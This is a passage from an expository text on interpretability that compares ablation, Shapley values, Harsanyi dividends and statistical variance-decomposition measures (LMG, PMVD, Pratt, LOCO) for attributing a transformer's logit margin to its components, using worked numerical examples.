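In a transformer, the facts to hold fixed are the outputs of other components. Ordinary ablation holds none of them fixed, so it measures the total effect. Holding all of them fixed gives the direct effect, and Gupta and colleagues' experiments hold only some. An auditor who wants to know whether a component was used in a decision should hold its backups at their original outputs. If the question is whether removing the component would stop a behaviour, the auditor should let the backups' outputs change, as they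 would in practice.

But holding components fixed can give the wrong answer when the later component is an eraser. In another of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin then adds poison only because the antidote is there, and the victim survives. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the definition counts the antidote as a cause of survival. Most people would disagree, since without the antidote there would have been no poison.

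Halpern's remedy is to give less weight to abnormal situations. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) had added this idea to an earlier version of the definition. The abnormal situation here is poison with no antidote. The equivalent in a transformer is a component that erases something no other component wrote.

When a component has a large direct effect but a small ablation effect, an auditor needs to know which later components changed. If another head took over the removed component's role, the model had been using that component, and ablation understated its contribution. If a later component had been erasing the removed component's output and stopped when that output disappeared, most of the output never affected the answer, and the small ablation effect is the better measure.

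## Shapley values: averaging over every order

An ablation score measures a component's effect while all the other components are in place, so it misses a backup such as B. Shapley values, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, also count the component's effect when some or all of the others are missing.

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a payoff for every possible group of them, called a coalition. In a network, the players are components. The payoff v(S) is the margin when the components in coalition S are active and all the others are at their reference values. With A, B and C as the players and zero as the reference, the small network has eight payoffs:

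| Active components | None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0 | 4 | 2 | −1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose we activate the components one at a time and credit each with the change it makes. If A comes before B, A gets 4 and B gets nothing. If B comes first, B gets 2 and A gets the remaining 2. C gets −1 either way. A comes before B in half of the six possible orders, so the averages are 3 for A, 1 for B and −1 for C. These are the Shapley values, and they add up to the margin of 3. For n components, the formula is:

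φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every coalition S that doesn't contain component i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The two directions of activation patching correspond to two positions in the order. Removing a component from the original run measures what it adds when it comes last, and restoring it in the contrasting run measures what it adds when it comes first. A's Shapley value of 3 is the average of its scores on those two tests (2 and 4), and B's value of 1 is the average of 0 and 2. Averaging the two scores gives the Shapley value whenever components interact only in pairs. If three or more interact, the positions in between matter too.

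### What the axioms require

Only Shapley values satisfy four axioms together. One of these, efficiency, is another name for completeness. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban, 2026) explains that complete scores divide the whole payoff only if the payoff with no components active is zero. If the margin is 3 with every component active and 2 with none, the scores add up to the difference, 1, and an auditor has to calculate percentages of 1 rather than 3.

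Symmetry requires equal scores for two heads that add the same amount to every coalition. The null player axiom requires a score of 0 for a head that never changes the payoff, whichever other heads are active. In the earlier example, this separates B, whose Shapley value is 1, from the disconnected component D, whose Shapley value is 0.

Additivity, like the linearity axiom for integrated gradients, requires a component's score for the sum of two payoffs to equal the sum of its scores for each. A head's score for a payoff averaged over prompts is therefore the average of its scores on each prompt. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) suggests that hospitals that can't share patient data could use this property by each scoring a model's neurons on their own data and combining the results.

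The proof that these axioms allow only one answer splits a game into very simple ones. Each simple game pays a fixed amount when every member of some group is active, and nothing otherwise. The small network is the sum of four simple games, which pay:

- 4 if A is active
- 2 if B is active
- −1 if C is active
- −2 if A and B are both active.

In a simple game, components outside the group are null players, so they get 0. The group's members are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares, and efficiency makes the shares add up to the game's total value. A and B therefore each get −1 from the last game. By additivity, A's total is 4 − 1 = 3 and B's is 2 − 1 = 1. Every game splits into simple games in exactly one way, so no other scores satisfy all four axioms.

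In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) question additivity, which game theorists have long considered harder to justify than the other axioms. Without additivity, a rule that gives null players 0 and divides the payoff equally among everyone else would also satisfy the axioms. In the small network, A, B and C would then get 1 each, even though C works against the answer. So the scores are informative largely because of additivity. It is easier to defend for logits and averages over prompts, where the sum of two payoffs has a clear meaning, than for games in general.

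### One network, many games

The axioms give unique scores only after someone has chosen the game. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) argues that researchers have chosen it in so many ways that uniqueness no longer justifies any particular method. All the scores below are Shapley values for the same small network, and each row satisfies all four axioms.

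| Game | A | B | C | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff is the margin, with references of 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | not a player |
| Same, but A's reference is 0.5 | 1 | 1 | −1 | not a player |
| Same as the first, but with A split into two halves | 2.67 in total | 1.33 | −1 | not a player |
| Payoff is 1 if the margin is positive, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | not a player |
| S is also a player and responds to its current input | 1.33 | 0.33 | −1 | 2.33 |
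| S is also a player and keeps its original output | 0 | 0 | −1 | 4 |

The last two rows differ in what "active" means. In the last row, an active component writes what it wrote in the original run, regardless of which other components are active. The payoff is then a sum of the components' separate contributions, so the order makes no difference and the Shapley values equal direct logit attribution.

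The same thing can happen when researchers choose a payoff that takes less compute to evaluate. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, build payoffs from attention weights and gradients to avoid rerunning the model for every coalition. Their simplest payoff adds up one number for each input token, so each token's Shapley value is its own number, and satisfying the axioms is no extra evidence for that number. Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that scores from a substitute payoff describe the model only as well as the substitute does.

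Splitting or merging components changes the shares without changing the network. If we divide A into two components that each output 0.5, S receives three interchangeable inputs. Each gets a third of the 4 units, so A's total falls from 3 to 2.67 and B's share rises from 1 to 1.33. If we keep splitting every component into smaller pieces, the scores approach integrated gradients. An auditor who moves from whole heads to Oskin's channels could see similar shifts. Merging can also hide contributions. If we merged B and C into one component, its score would be 0, because B's support and C's opposition cancel.

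Kumar and colleagues describe how this could affect a fairness audit. Suppose a model uses a sensitive feature and a harmless-looking one that always matches it. An auditor who lists both as players will get different scores from one who lists only the sensitive feature, even for features without a duplicate. An unduplicated feature comes before the duplicated information in a third of the orders instead of half, because either copy can now come before it.

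### Intervening or conditioning

The payoffs so far are interventional, because we set the missing components to reference values. A conditional payoff is the average margin over all runs in which the components in S had the same outputs as in the run under study. We don't change any components to compute it.

Conditional payoffs can give credit to a feature the model never uses. In Sundararajan and Najmi's example, a model receives x and y but outputs only y². The input to be explained is x = 5 and y = 5, and in the data x is 5 only when y is 5. Knowing that x is 5 therefore reveals y, and each feature gets half of the 22.5 by which the output exceeds its average. In a linear model of diabetes progression, seven of the ten features had a coefficient of zero, but conditional Shapley values gave them non-zero scores, while interventional Shapley values gave them scores of zero.

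Some researchers want this behaviour, since it can reveal that a permitted feature stands in for a forbidden one. But a conditional payoff is hard to estimate. If no other case in the data has exactly the same value of any feature, knowing one feature identifies the case. Whichever feature comes first then gets all the credit, so averaging over every order gives every feature the same score. Component outputs are long lists of numbers that rarely repeat exactly, so they would have the same problem. Treating nearby values as equal helps, but then the scores depend on how near the values have to be.

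Like ablation, interventional payoffs put the model in states it never reaches on its own. Shapley values make this problem worse, because half of their weight comes from runs missing at least about half of the other components. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two payoffs a catch-22. They also cite a 2020 demonstration in which Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated on real inputs but behaved differently on the artificial ones used to calculate the scores, so the explanations made them look fair.

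For components, intervention is still the better choice in most audits, because an auditor usually wants to know what the network used rather than what can be inferred about the decision from a component's output.

### Estimating the average

Computing exact Shapley values requires a run for every coalition, which *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) calls intractable for the number of heads in a language model. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so the computation would need about 2 × 10⁴³ runs.

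Researchers instead sample random orders and average the results. Each order takes about one run per component and gives every component one measurement. In the small network, A's measurement is either 4 or 2, so its standard deviation is 1. The standard error is 0.1 after 100 orders and 0.01 after 10,000. With only five orders, there is a 1 in 32 chance that A always comes before B, which would make B's estimate 0.

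Checking completeness can't reveal this kind of error, because the changes within any single order already add up to the full payoff. An auditor should ask for confidence intervals instead.

Ghorbani and Zou use two shortcuts. They remove components in a random order, and once performance falls below a threshold, they assume the remaining components add nothing. They also stop sampling a component once they are confident it is inside or outside the top 100. On an image network with 2,976 filters (groups of neurons that look for the same pattern across an image), the second shortcut cut the number of samples from about 100,000 to under 10,000 for most filters. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.988 with the slower method's ranking.

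The first shortcut is riskier for a single decision's margin than for accuracy, which Ghorbani and Zou measured. Accuracy becomes negligible when enough of a network is missing, but a margin can still change a lot in a badly damaged network. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* describes a similar rule, which stops when fewer than half of the heads remain. This ignores contributions to small coalitions, including many in which a backup's main component is absent.

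### Filters, heads, and queries, keys and values

Ghorbani and Zou applied their method to the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier. They used accuracy as the payoff and each filter's mean output as its reference. Removing the 10 filters with the highest Shapley values cut accuracy from 74 to 38 percent, and removing 20 cut it to 8 percent. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. The method found filters that the network depends on, but this test doesn't show whether it gave each one the right share. In a face recognition model that was less accurate for Black women, the method also identified a few filters responsible for the disparity. Switching them off reduced the disparity without much loss of overall accuracy.

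For transformers, *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) gives each attention head a gate that is either open or closed. The payoff is the model's score on a task minus its score with every head removed. Like the scores for Inception-v3, these values describe performance over a set of examples, not what a head contributed to one answer.

Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, use a much smaller game, which they play separately for each head. The players are the head's query, key and value vectors. Each comes either from the original prompt or from a contrasting one, so there are only eight coalitions and no sampling is necessary. The query's share is:

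φ_Q = ⅓[v(Q) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(QK) − v(K)] + ⅙[v(QV) − v(V)] + ⅓[v(QKV) − v(KV)]

When GPT-2 small had to name the person receiving an object, the heads that write the name depended mainly on their queries, while the heads that steer other heads' attention depended mainly on their keys. UNPACK always assigns a third each to the query, key and value. Their Shapley values are equal only in some cases, such as when a head has an effect only if all three vectors come from the original prompt.

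The payoff in this game measures how closely the head's output points in a direction that separates the two answers, rather than the margin itself, so it leaves out how later components respond. Saurez and colleagues also pass the shares backwards from layer to layer, and the combined scores are no longer Shapley values for the whole network. Sundararajan and Najmi show that applying Shapley values one step at a time to a product of three equal inputs gives the same uneven shares as AttnLRP's halving rule, instead of a third each.

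### A relevant feature with a score of zero

Researchers who use formal logic have made the most sustained criticism of Shapley explanations. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. Any other feature is irrelevant, and changing the prediction never requires changing that feature. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant feature can have a larger Shapley value than a relevant one in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables.

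*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, each 0 or 1. The output is 1 whenever the first input is 1. If the first input is 0, the output is −0.5 when the second is 0 and 1.5 when the second is 1. When both inputs are 1, the first alone guarantees the output, so only the first is relevant.

The payoff here is the expected output given the inputs we know. It is 0.75 when we know neither. Learning the first input before the second raises the payoff by 0.25, but learning it after the second lowers the payoff by 0.25, so the first input's Shapley value is the average, 0. The second input's is 0.25. Using a fixed reference of 0 for both inputs doesn't solve the problem, because the first input then scores 0.5 and the second scores 1.

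One could reply that the two approaches measure different things. Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate this and argue that a score above zero will still mislead people if the feature plays no part in keeping or changing the prediction. The second input does change what we expect before we know the first, and the Shapley value measures that correctly, but an auditor can't learn from it what guaranteed the output.

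*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) makes the general point that a Shapley value of zero doesn't show that a feature had no effect, since positive and negative effects can cancel. The paper adds that nobody has established how often this happens in practice. A positive value doesn't show that the full model needs the feature, either. B has a value of 1, although removing it from the intact network doesn't change the margin.

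The critics have changed their position. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called Shapley explanations fundamentally flawed and suggested that some coalitions shouldn't count. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) instead attributed the problem to the payoff. Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley values but set the payoff to 1 if a coalition's values guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. In their example, the first input then gets a Shapley value of 1 and the second gets 0.

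This repair has two drawbacks. Guaranteeing a prediction means ruling out every exception, and *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that even deciding whether a feature is relevant is computationally intractable in general for very simple classes of models. Létoffé and colleagues therefore check only a sample of cases for complex models. The new payoff also can't produce negative scores, because knowing more never removes a guarantee. In the small network, a payoff of this kind gives A and B 0.5 each and C 0, so an auditor wouldn't learn that C opposed the answer.

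Létoffé and colleagues compared the highest-ranked features under the two payoffs on 11 datasets. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was 0.84 for one decision tree and 0.70 for another, but 0.21 or less for six of the other models. These results are more mixed than their conclusion that the rankings were essentially uncorrelated.

### What an averaged score can't predict

Kumar and colleagues also object that a Shapley value doesn't predict what will happen if someone acts on it. A's value is 3, but switching A on or off changes the margin by either 4 or 2. An auditor who wants to know the effect of a particular change should test that change.

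Another objection is that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, but Shapley values with an average as the reference explain why the output differs from that average, which may not correspond to any real case. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest choosing a reference that fits the question. For someone refused a loan, the reference could match the applicant on everything they can't change, such as age, so that only the features they can change receive credit. In a transformer, a contrasting prompt serves the same purpose.

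Choosing a better reference won't make the scores easier to interpret. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues, in which many data scientists misunderstood Shapley-based scores but still used them to judge whether a model was ready to deploy.

### Reporting interactions separately

The split into simple games also offers an alternative to dividing everything among individual components. The amount each game pays is called a Harsanyi dividend. For the pair A and B, it is:

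v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅) = 4 − 4 − 2 + 0 = −2

A negative dividend means the two components are partly redundant, and a positive one means they achieve more together than separately. An auditor could report 4 for A, 2 for B, −1 for C and −2 for the overlap between A and B. These numbers still add up to 3, and the redundancy is now listed separately instead of being folded into the Shapley values of 3 for A and 1 for B. In larger games, interaction indices summarise such effects by averaging this kind of difference over the possible sets of other active components.

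The number of terms grows quickly with group size, as GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) therefore approximates each head's Shapley value by its own dividend plus half of its dividends with every other head. The paper's payoff measures how varied the heads' attention patterns are, so the scores don't measure what a head contributed to an answer.

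Leaving out larger groups can also cause serious errors when components back each other up. Suppose any one of three heads is enough to raise the margin by 1, with no further gain from the others. Each head then has a dividend of 1, each pair has −1, and all three together have 1. An approximation that stops at pairs gives each head 1 − ½ − ½ = 0, while its true Shapley value is ⅓.

### Does the order of layers settle the matter?

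Shapley values weight every order equally, even when some make little causal sense. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) drops the symmetry axiom and lets the user give some orders more weight. The other three axioms still hold. Placing known causes before their effects gives more credit to root causes, while placing them after gives more to immediate causes.

Frye and colleagues tested this on a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race before features such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict several of the later features. Kumar and colleagues see this sensitivity to the user's prior knowledge as a serious limitation.

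Knowing the order of a transformer's layers does not settle which orders to use. In the small network, A and B come before S. Suppose S is also a player and responds to its current input. Activating the components in layer order gives S all 4 units and A and B nothing, because their outputs have no effect until S is active. Activating S first gives A an average of 3 units, B an average of 1, and S nothing.

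The conditional payoffs that Frye and colleagues use reverse the result. Once we know the outputs of A and B, we also know the output of S, so S gets no credit under layer order. The architecture determines which components can affect which others, but not whether the credit should go to the components that supplied the information or to the one that wrote the result. Heads in the same layer also have no order among themselves, so dividing credit between them still requires averaging or some other rule.

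## The statistics dispute over dividing explained variance

Researchers who use a regression to predict an outcome often want to know how much of its success is due to each predictor. *The Importance of Variable Importance* (Coleman, 2022) traces the first proposed measure to 1921. The answer is simple when the predictors are uncorrelated, but statisticians still disagree about how to divide the credit when they are correlated, as the outputs of a transformer's components often are.

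A linear regression with two predictors has the form:

Y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + error

The explained variance is the part of Y's variation across cases that the predictors account for, and R² is that part as a proportion of the total. Write v₁ and v₂ for the predictors' variances and ρ for their correlation. Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, starts from this formula:

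explained variance = β₁²v₁ + β₂²v₂ + 2β₁β₂√(v₁v₂)ρ

If ρ is 0, the last term disappears and each predictor has its own term. The order of adding the predictors then makes no difference, so their shares are unique. If ρ isn't 0, the last term belongs to both predictors, and the formula doesn't determine how to divide it.

### One regression, several answers

Suppose a regression predicts students' marks from the hours they study (X₁) and the lessons they attend (X₂). Both predictors have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The coefficient is 2 for study and 1 for attendance, so the explained variance is 4 + 1 + 2 = 7.

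One way to divide the 7 is to add the predictors one at a time and record how much the explained variance rises. Study alone explains:

cov(X₁, Y)² / v₁ = (2 + 0.5)² = 6.25

When hours of study enter the model first, they explain 6.25 units of variance. They would explain 4 if study and attendance were uncorrelated, but students who study more also tend to attend more, so hours of study partly predict the effect of attendance. Adding attendance then contributes only 0.75. In the opposite order, attendance explains 4 and study adds 3. Statistical software multiplies these increases by the number of cases and reports them as sequential sums of squares. The increases total 7 in either order, but attendance's share is more than five times as large when it comes first.

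In 1980, Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed averaging over all orders. Their measure, LMG, gives 4.625 to study and 2.375 to attendance. It is the Shapley value for a game in which the players are predictors and the payoff is the variance a coalition explains. Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss picture the two-predictor case as an overlap in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021). Only study can explain 3 of the units, only attendance can explain 0.75, and LMG splits the remaining 3.25 equally.

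Grömping derives a formula that shows what the averaging does:

LMG share of X₁ = β₁²v₁ + β₁β₂√(v₁v₂)ρ + ½(β₂²v₂ − β₁²v₁)ρ²

The formula gives each predictor its own term plus half of the shared term, then moves some credit from the predictor with the larger term to the one with the smaller term. For the study predictor, this gives 4 + 1 − 0.375 = 4.625.

Barry Feldman's alternative, the proportional marginal variance decomposition (PMVD), also averages over orders but gives them unequal weights. For p predictors, the weight of an order r is proportional to:

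L(r) = ∏ 1 / (variance all predictors explain − variance the first i explain), for i = 1 to p − 1

An order gets a large weight if its early predictors leave little for the rest to explain. Starting with study leaves 0.75 and starting with attendance leaves 3, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Study's share is 0.8 × 6.25 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.6, which leaves 1.4 for attendance. With two predictors, this is the same as dividing the shared term in proportion to the predictors' own terms, here 4 to 1. Grömping notes that this shortcut fails for three or more predictors.

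A third measure needs no orders at all. Hoffman proposed it in 1960, and it now usually carries the name of John Pratt, who defended it in 1987. It multiplies a predictor's coefficient by its covariance with the outcome:

Pratt share of X₁ = β₁ × cov(X₁, Y) = 2 × 2.5 = 5

This equals the predictor's own term plus half of the shared term, or LMG without the transfer.

| Measure | Study | Attendance | Sum |
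|---|---|---|---|
| Added first | 6.25 | 4 | 10.25 |
| Added last | 3 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| LMG | 4.625 | 2.375 | 7 |
| PMVD | 5.6 | 1.4 | 7 |
| Pratt | 5 | 2 | 7 |

The measures also differ on real data. *Variable importance in regression models* (Grömping, 2015), a later review, compared them on a regression that predicts fertility in 182 Swiss provinces. Grömping set aside the order-dependent measure, and all the others ranked education first among the five predictors. But PMVD and Pratt's measure gave education a large share and army exam results a much smaller one, while LMG gave education less and the exams more.

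Some rankings of predictors don't depend on the order in which they are added. Dominance analysis, which David Budescu introduced in 1993, assigns the LMG shares and also compares predictors in pairs. One predictor completely dominates another if it adds more to the explained variance whichever other predictors are already in the model. Study completely dominates attendance because it adds more both when added first (6.25 against 4) and when added last (3 against 0.75). An auditor could defend such a ranking without defending equal weights for all orders. But the comparisons become confusing with many predictors, and Grömping thinks the effort is better spent on improving the model.

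### Criteria for a fair share

Grömping collects four criteria from the literature. The shares should add up to the explained variance, and none should be negative. A predictor whose coefficient is zero in the full model should get a share of zero (exclusion), and any other predictor should get a non-zero share (inclusion).

| Measure | Adds up | Never negative | Exclusion | Inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
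| Added first | no | yes | no | no |
| Added last | no | yes | yes | yes |
| LMG | yes | yes | no | yes |
| PMVD | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Pratt | yes | no | yes | no |

Feldman insisted on all four criteria and designed PMVD to meet them. Grömping considers the first two indispensable but rejects exclusion as a general rule. Pratt's supporters accept negative shares. Budescu also requires a measure to reflect what a predictor explains alone, what it adds to all the other predictors together, and what it adds to smaller subsets of them.

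LMG violates exclusion whenever an unused predictor is correlated with a used one. If attendance had a coefficient of 0 and study kept its coefficient of 2, the explained variance would be 4, and LMG would assign 0.5 to attendance and 3.5 to study.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what causes what, as Grömping shows with two causal diagrams. Both have three predictors and lead to the same regression, in which X₁ has a coefficient of zero. In the first diagram, X₁ affects the outcome through X₂ and X₃, so a share of zero would be wrong. In the second, X₂ affects X₁, X₃ and the outcome, but X₁ affects nothing, so its share should be zero.

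In the simpler case of the students, attending lessons may lead them to study more, with only study raising marks directly. Attendance then causes 1 unit of the variance in marks, all of it through study. Alternatively, studying may lead them to attend lessons that teach them nothing, in which case attendance causes none of the variance. The regression is the same in both cases, so LMG gives attendance 0.5 either way, halfway between the two correct answers.

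Grömping therefore sees LMG's transfer of credit as a precaution for when the causes are unknown, and prefers LMG for causal questions. As the correlations between predictors approach 1, their LMG shares become equal, while their PMVD shares still depend on the coefficients. Exclusion makes more sense for prediction, since a predictor with a zero coefficient adds nothing once the others are available. Coleman makes the same distinction, recommending LMG for explanation and PMVD for prediction.

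PMVD is also less stable than LMG. Grömping simulated regressions with four predictors, drawing 500 samples for each setting. PMVD's shares varied distinctly more from sample to sample when the predictors were positively correlated, although they were steadier for predictors whose true coefficient was zero.

### The case for Pratt's measure

Pratt derived his measure from a set of axioms that only it satisfies in full. As Grömping reports them, some are uncontroversial, such as that changing a predictor's units shouldn't change its importance. The distinctive ones concern regrouping predictors. Suppose several predictors have equal effects and equal correlations with each other, and we replace them with two sums, one of m predictors and one of n. Pratt requires the importance of the two sums to be in the ratio m to n.

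If three predictors each have a variance and coefficient of 1, and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, together they explain 6 units of variance. Any measure whose shares add up to that total and that treats the predictors alike gives each one 2. If we replace two of them with their sum, Pratt's measure gives the merged predictor 4 and the other 2, while LMG gives them 3.67 and 2.33. LMG therefore violates Pratt's requirement that merging predictors leave the shares of the others unchanged. Grömping finds this requirement plausible only for uncorrelated predictors, because the correlation between the merged predictor and the remaining one ought to affect their shares.

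The main objection to Pratt's measure is that it can be negative. Suppose hours of study and lessons attended each have variance 1, with regression coefficients of 2 and 1, and students who study more attend fewer lessons, with a correlation of −0.75. The explained variance is 4 + 1 − 3 = 2. Pratt's measure assigns 2.5 to study and −0.5 to attendance, or 125 and −25 percent. If the correlation were −0.5, attendance would get exactly 0 despite its coefficient of 1, which violates inclusion, the requirement that a predictor with a nonzero coefficient get a nonzero share.

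Many statisticians reject the measure because people who ask for a division of variance expect portions of a whole. According to Grömping, even its current advocates treat a negative share as abnormal and advise finding the cause before drawing conclusions. In this example, the share is negative because attendance makes marks more equal: it helps each student, but mostly those who study little. If everyone attended the same number of lessons and studied as before, the explained variance would rise from 2 to 4.

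Shapley's axioms can't settle the dispute, because Pratt's measure is a Shapley value too. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, mention a game in which a group's payoff is the variance of the sum of its members. A member's Shapley value is then its covariance with the total. In the original example, where the correlation is 0.5, the terms are 2X₁ for study and X₂ for attendance. The payoff is 4 for study alone, 1 for attendance alone and 7 for both. Study adds 4 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 5, which is the same as Pratt's share.

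In LMG's game, the payoff for a group of predictors is how well we could predict the marks if we knew only those predictors, whereas in Pratt's game it is how much the marks would vary if only those predictors' terms varied.

### Doubts about variance and relative importance

Variance may be the wrong quantity to divide. Grömping summarises three kinds of importance that the political scientist Christopher Achen distinguished in 1982. Theoretical importance is the effect of changing a predictor by one unit, which the coefficient gives if the units are natural. Level importance is how much the predictor contributes to the average outcome, calculated as the coefficient times the predictor's mean. Dispersion importance is how much the predictor's variation contributes to the outcome's variation. Achen thought researchers constantly reported dispersion importance, although they seldom wanted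 to know it.

If each lesson adds one mark and students attend ten lessons on average, attendance contributes ten marks to the average mark. If every student attends exactly ten, attendance still contributes ten marks but explains none of the variance in marks.

Other critics reject relative importance altogether, as Andrew Ehrenberg did in a 1990 comment titled "The Unimportance of Relative Importance". Grömping partly agrees, and considers a detailed causal model far more useful than a set of shares. People often want shares to help them decide where to intervene, but an intervention can also change the correlations between predictors, so the outcome's variance may not respond as the shares suggest. Grömping still thinks predictors with large shares are natural candidates for intervention when no causal model is available. The 2015 review predicts that statisticians will never agree on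 a unique division for correlated predictors.

### Shapley values or leaving one predictor out

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, recommend against Shapley values for general use. They prefer a version of LOCO, short for "leave out covariates", which compares the best prediction from all the predictors with the best prediction from all but one:

LOCO = average of (prediction with X₁ − prediction without X₁)²

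LOCO has a plain meaning: how much worse the predictions get without the predictor. In a linear regression, this is the variance a predictor explains when added last, so the score is 3 for study and 0.75 for attendance. LMG averages such scores over models of every size. Verdinelli and Wasserman ask why a predictor's performance in the smaller models should matter, since most of them predict badly. Shabuz and Garthwaite (2019) raise the same objection in *Contribution of individual variables to the regression sum of squares*. Verdinelli and Wasserman also see no reason to expect importance to add up when predictors interact.

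Their strongest argument is about copies. If a predictor has an exact copy, LOCO gives it 0 because the copy replaces it, just as a backup head can replace the one an auditor removes. Shapley values divide the credit among the copies instead, but with a hundred copies, each one looks negligible. Because these Shapley values use conditional payoffs, they also credit copies that the model doesn't use. Suppose five predictors are always equal, each with a variance of 1, and the model gives four of them a coefficient of 1 and the fifth a coefficient of 0. Together they explain 16 units of variance, and each gets 3.2, including the fifth.

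Dividing LOCO by the part of the predictor's variance that the others can't predict corrects it for correlation. In the example, that part is 0.75 for both predictors, so study scores 4 and attendance 1, the squares of their coefficients. The correction is complete only for linear models. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2021) goes further and defines a score as the value LOCO would have if the predictor were independent of the others. But this requires predictions for combinations of values that hardly ever occur, where the fitted model may be badly wrong. In the paper's simulation of such a case, the score was much too low, and ablation carries a similar risk.

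Owen and Prieur defend Shapley values for functions with correlated inputs. An older way of dividing variance among such inputs doesn't work even for ordinary correlated normal variables. It can also produce negative scores, so an input that the function uses could rank below one that it ignores. Shapley effects, which extend LMG to nonlinear functions, are never negative and exist for any function with finite variance.

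Shapley effects are also equal for inputs that determine each other. In one of Owen and Prieur's examples, the function is 10⁶x₁ + x₂, and x₁ always equals 10⁶x₂. x₁ has a much larger coefficient and variance, which suggests that it matters far more, but the two inputs have equal Shapley effects. Owen and Prieur find this reasonable because knowing either input is enough to know the output.

Owen and Prieur agree with Verdinelli and Wasserman on the mathematics. If the output is x₁, with a variance of 1, then the Shapley effect of x₂ is ρ²/2. Owen and Prieur accept this because x₂ carries information about the output, while Verdinelli and Wasserman want a score of zero because the function doesn't use x₂. An auditor who asks what a network used should side with Verdinelli and Wasserman here, but LOCO's score of zero for a copied predictor would mislead the same auditor.

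### Outcomes that are counts or choices

Ordinary R² suits outcomes measured on a continuous scale. In January 2026, Acemoglu and colleagues extended the averaging approach to generalised linear models, which include regressions for counts and yes-or-no outcomes. They replace R² with a version based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

R²_KL = 1 − K(data, fitted model) / K(data, model with only a constant)

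K is twice the difference in log-likelihood between a model that fits every observation perfectly and the model in question. The measure is 0 for a model without predictors and 1 for a perfect fit, and adding a predictor never lowers it. Averaging each predictor's increase over all orders of adding the predictors therefore gives non-negative shares that add up to the total. For a linear regression, these shares are the same as LMG's.

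The fixed scale makes the shares easier to interpret. In data on visits to the doctor, nine predictors together explained 22.1 percent by this measure. The largest share, 12.5 percentage points, belonged to the number of days on which illness had reduced a person's activity. McFadden's R², another common measure, gave that predictor only 8.8 points because the measure's maximum in these data was 0.71 instead of 1. In a model of car insurance claims, the type of car had a share of 2.92 units of log-likelihood, which might look substantial even though the whole model explained only 3.4 percent. The extension improves the scale but does not settle the dispute over correlated predictors.

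### Variance shares of a logit

None of these statistical papers applies its measures to a transformer's logits. The rest of this section does so with an original derivation, and the numerical cases are illustrations, not experiments.

Take a set of prompts and a fixed pair of answers, such as yes and no. Let M be the logit margin on a prompt and mⱼ the direct contribution of component j, calculated by direct logit attribution with the normalisation divisor from that prompt's own run. These contributions add up to M on every prompt, so the variance of M across prompts divides exactly:

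var(M) = cov(m₁ + m₂ + …, M) = cov(m₁, M) + cov(m₂, M) + …

This is a regression in which the contributions are the predictors, every coefficient is 1 and there is no error. Pratt's measure is the coefficient times the covariance, so component j's share is cov(mⱼ, M). Expanding it shows when a share is negative:

cov(mⱼ, M) = var(mⱼ) + sum of cov(mⱼ, mₖ) over all other components k

The first term, the component's own variance, can't be negative, so the share falls below zero only if the covariance between the component's contribution and the others' is negative and larger in magnitude than that variance.

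A suppressing component can do this. Suppose a copying head adds 4 to the margin on half the prompts and 0 on the rest, and a later head subtracts half of what the copying head added.

| Component | Contribution on half the prompts | Contribution on the rest | Covariance share | LMG share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying head | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Suppressing head | −2 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Margin | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

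LMG can't distinguish the two heads, because the contribution of either one is enough to predict the margin perfectly. The covariance shares show that one head creates differences between prompts and the other reduces them. Real models contain both kinds of head. Most statisticians consider it essential to ban negative shares, but the ban would prevent an auditor from seeing that the two heads have opposite effects.

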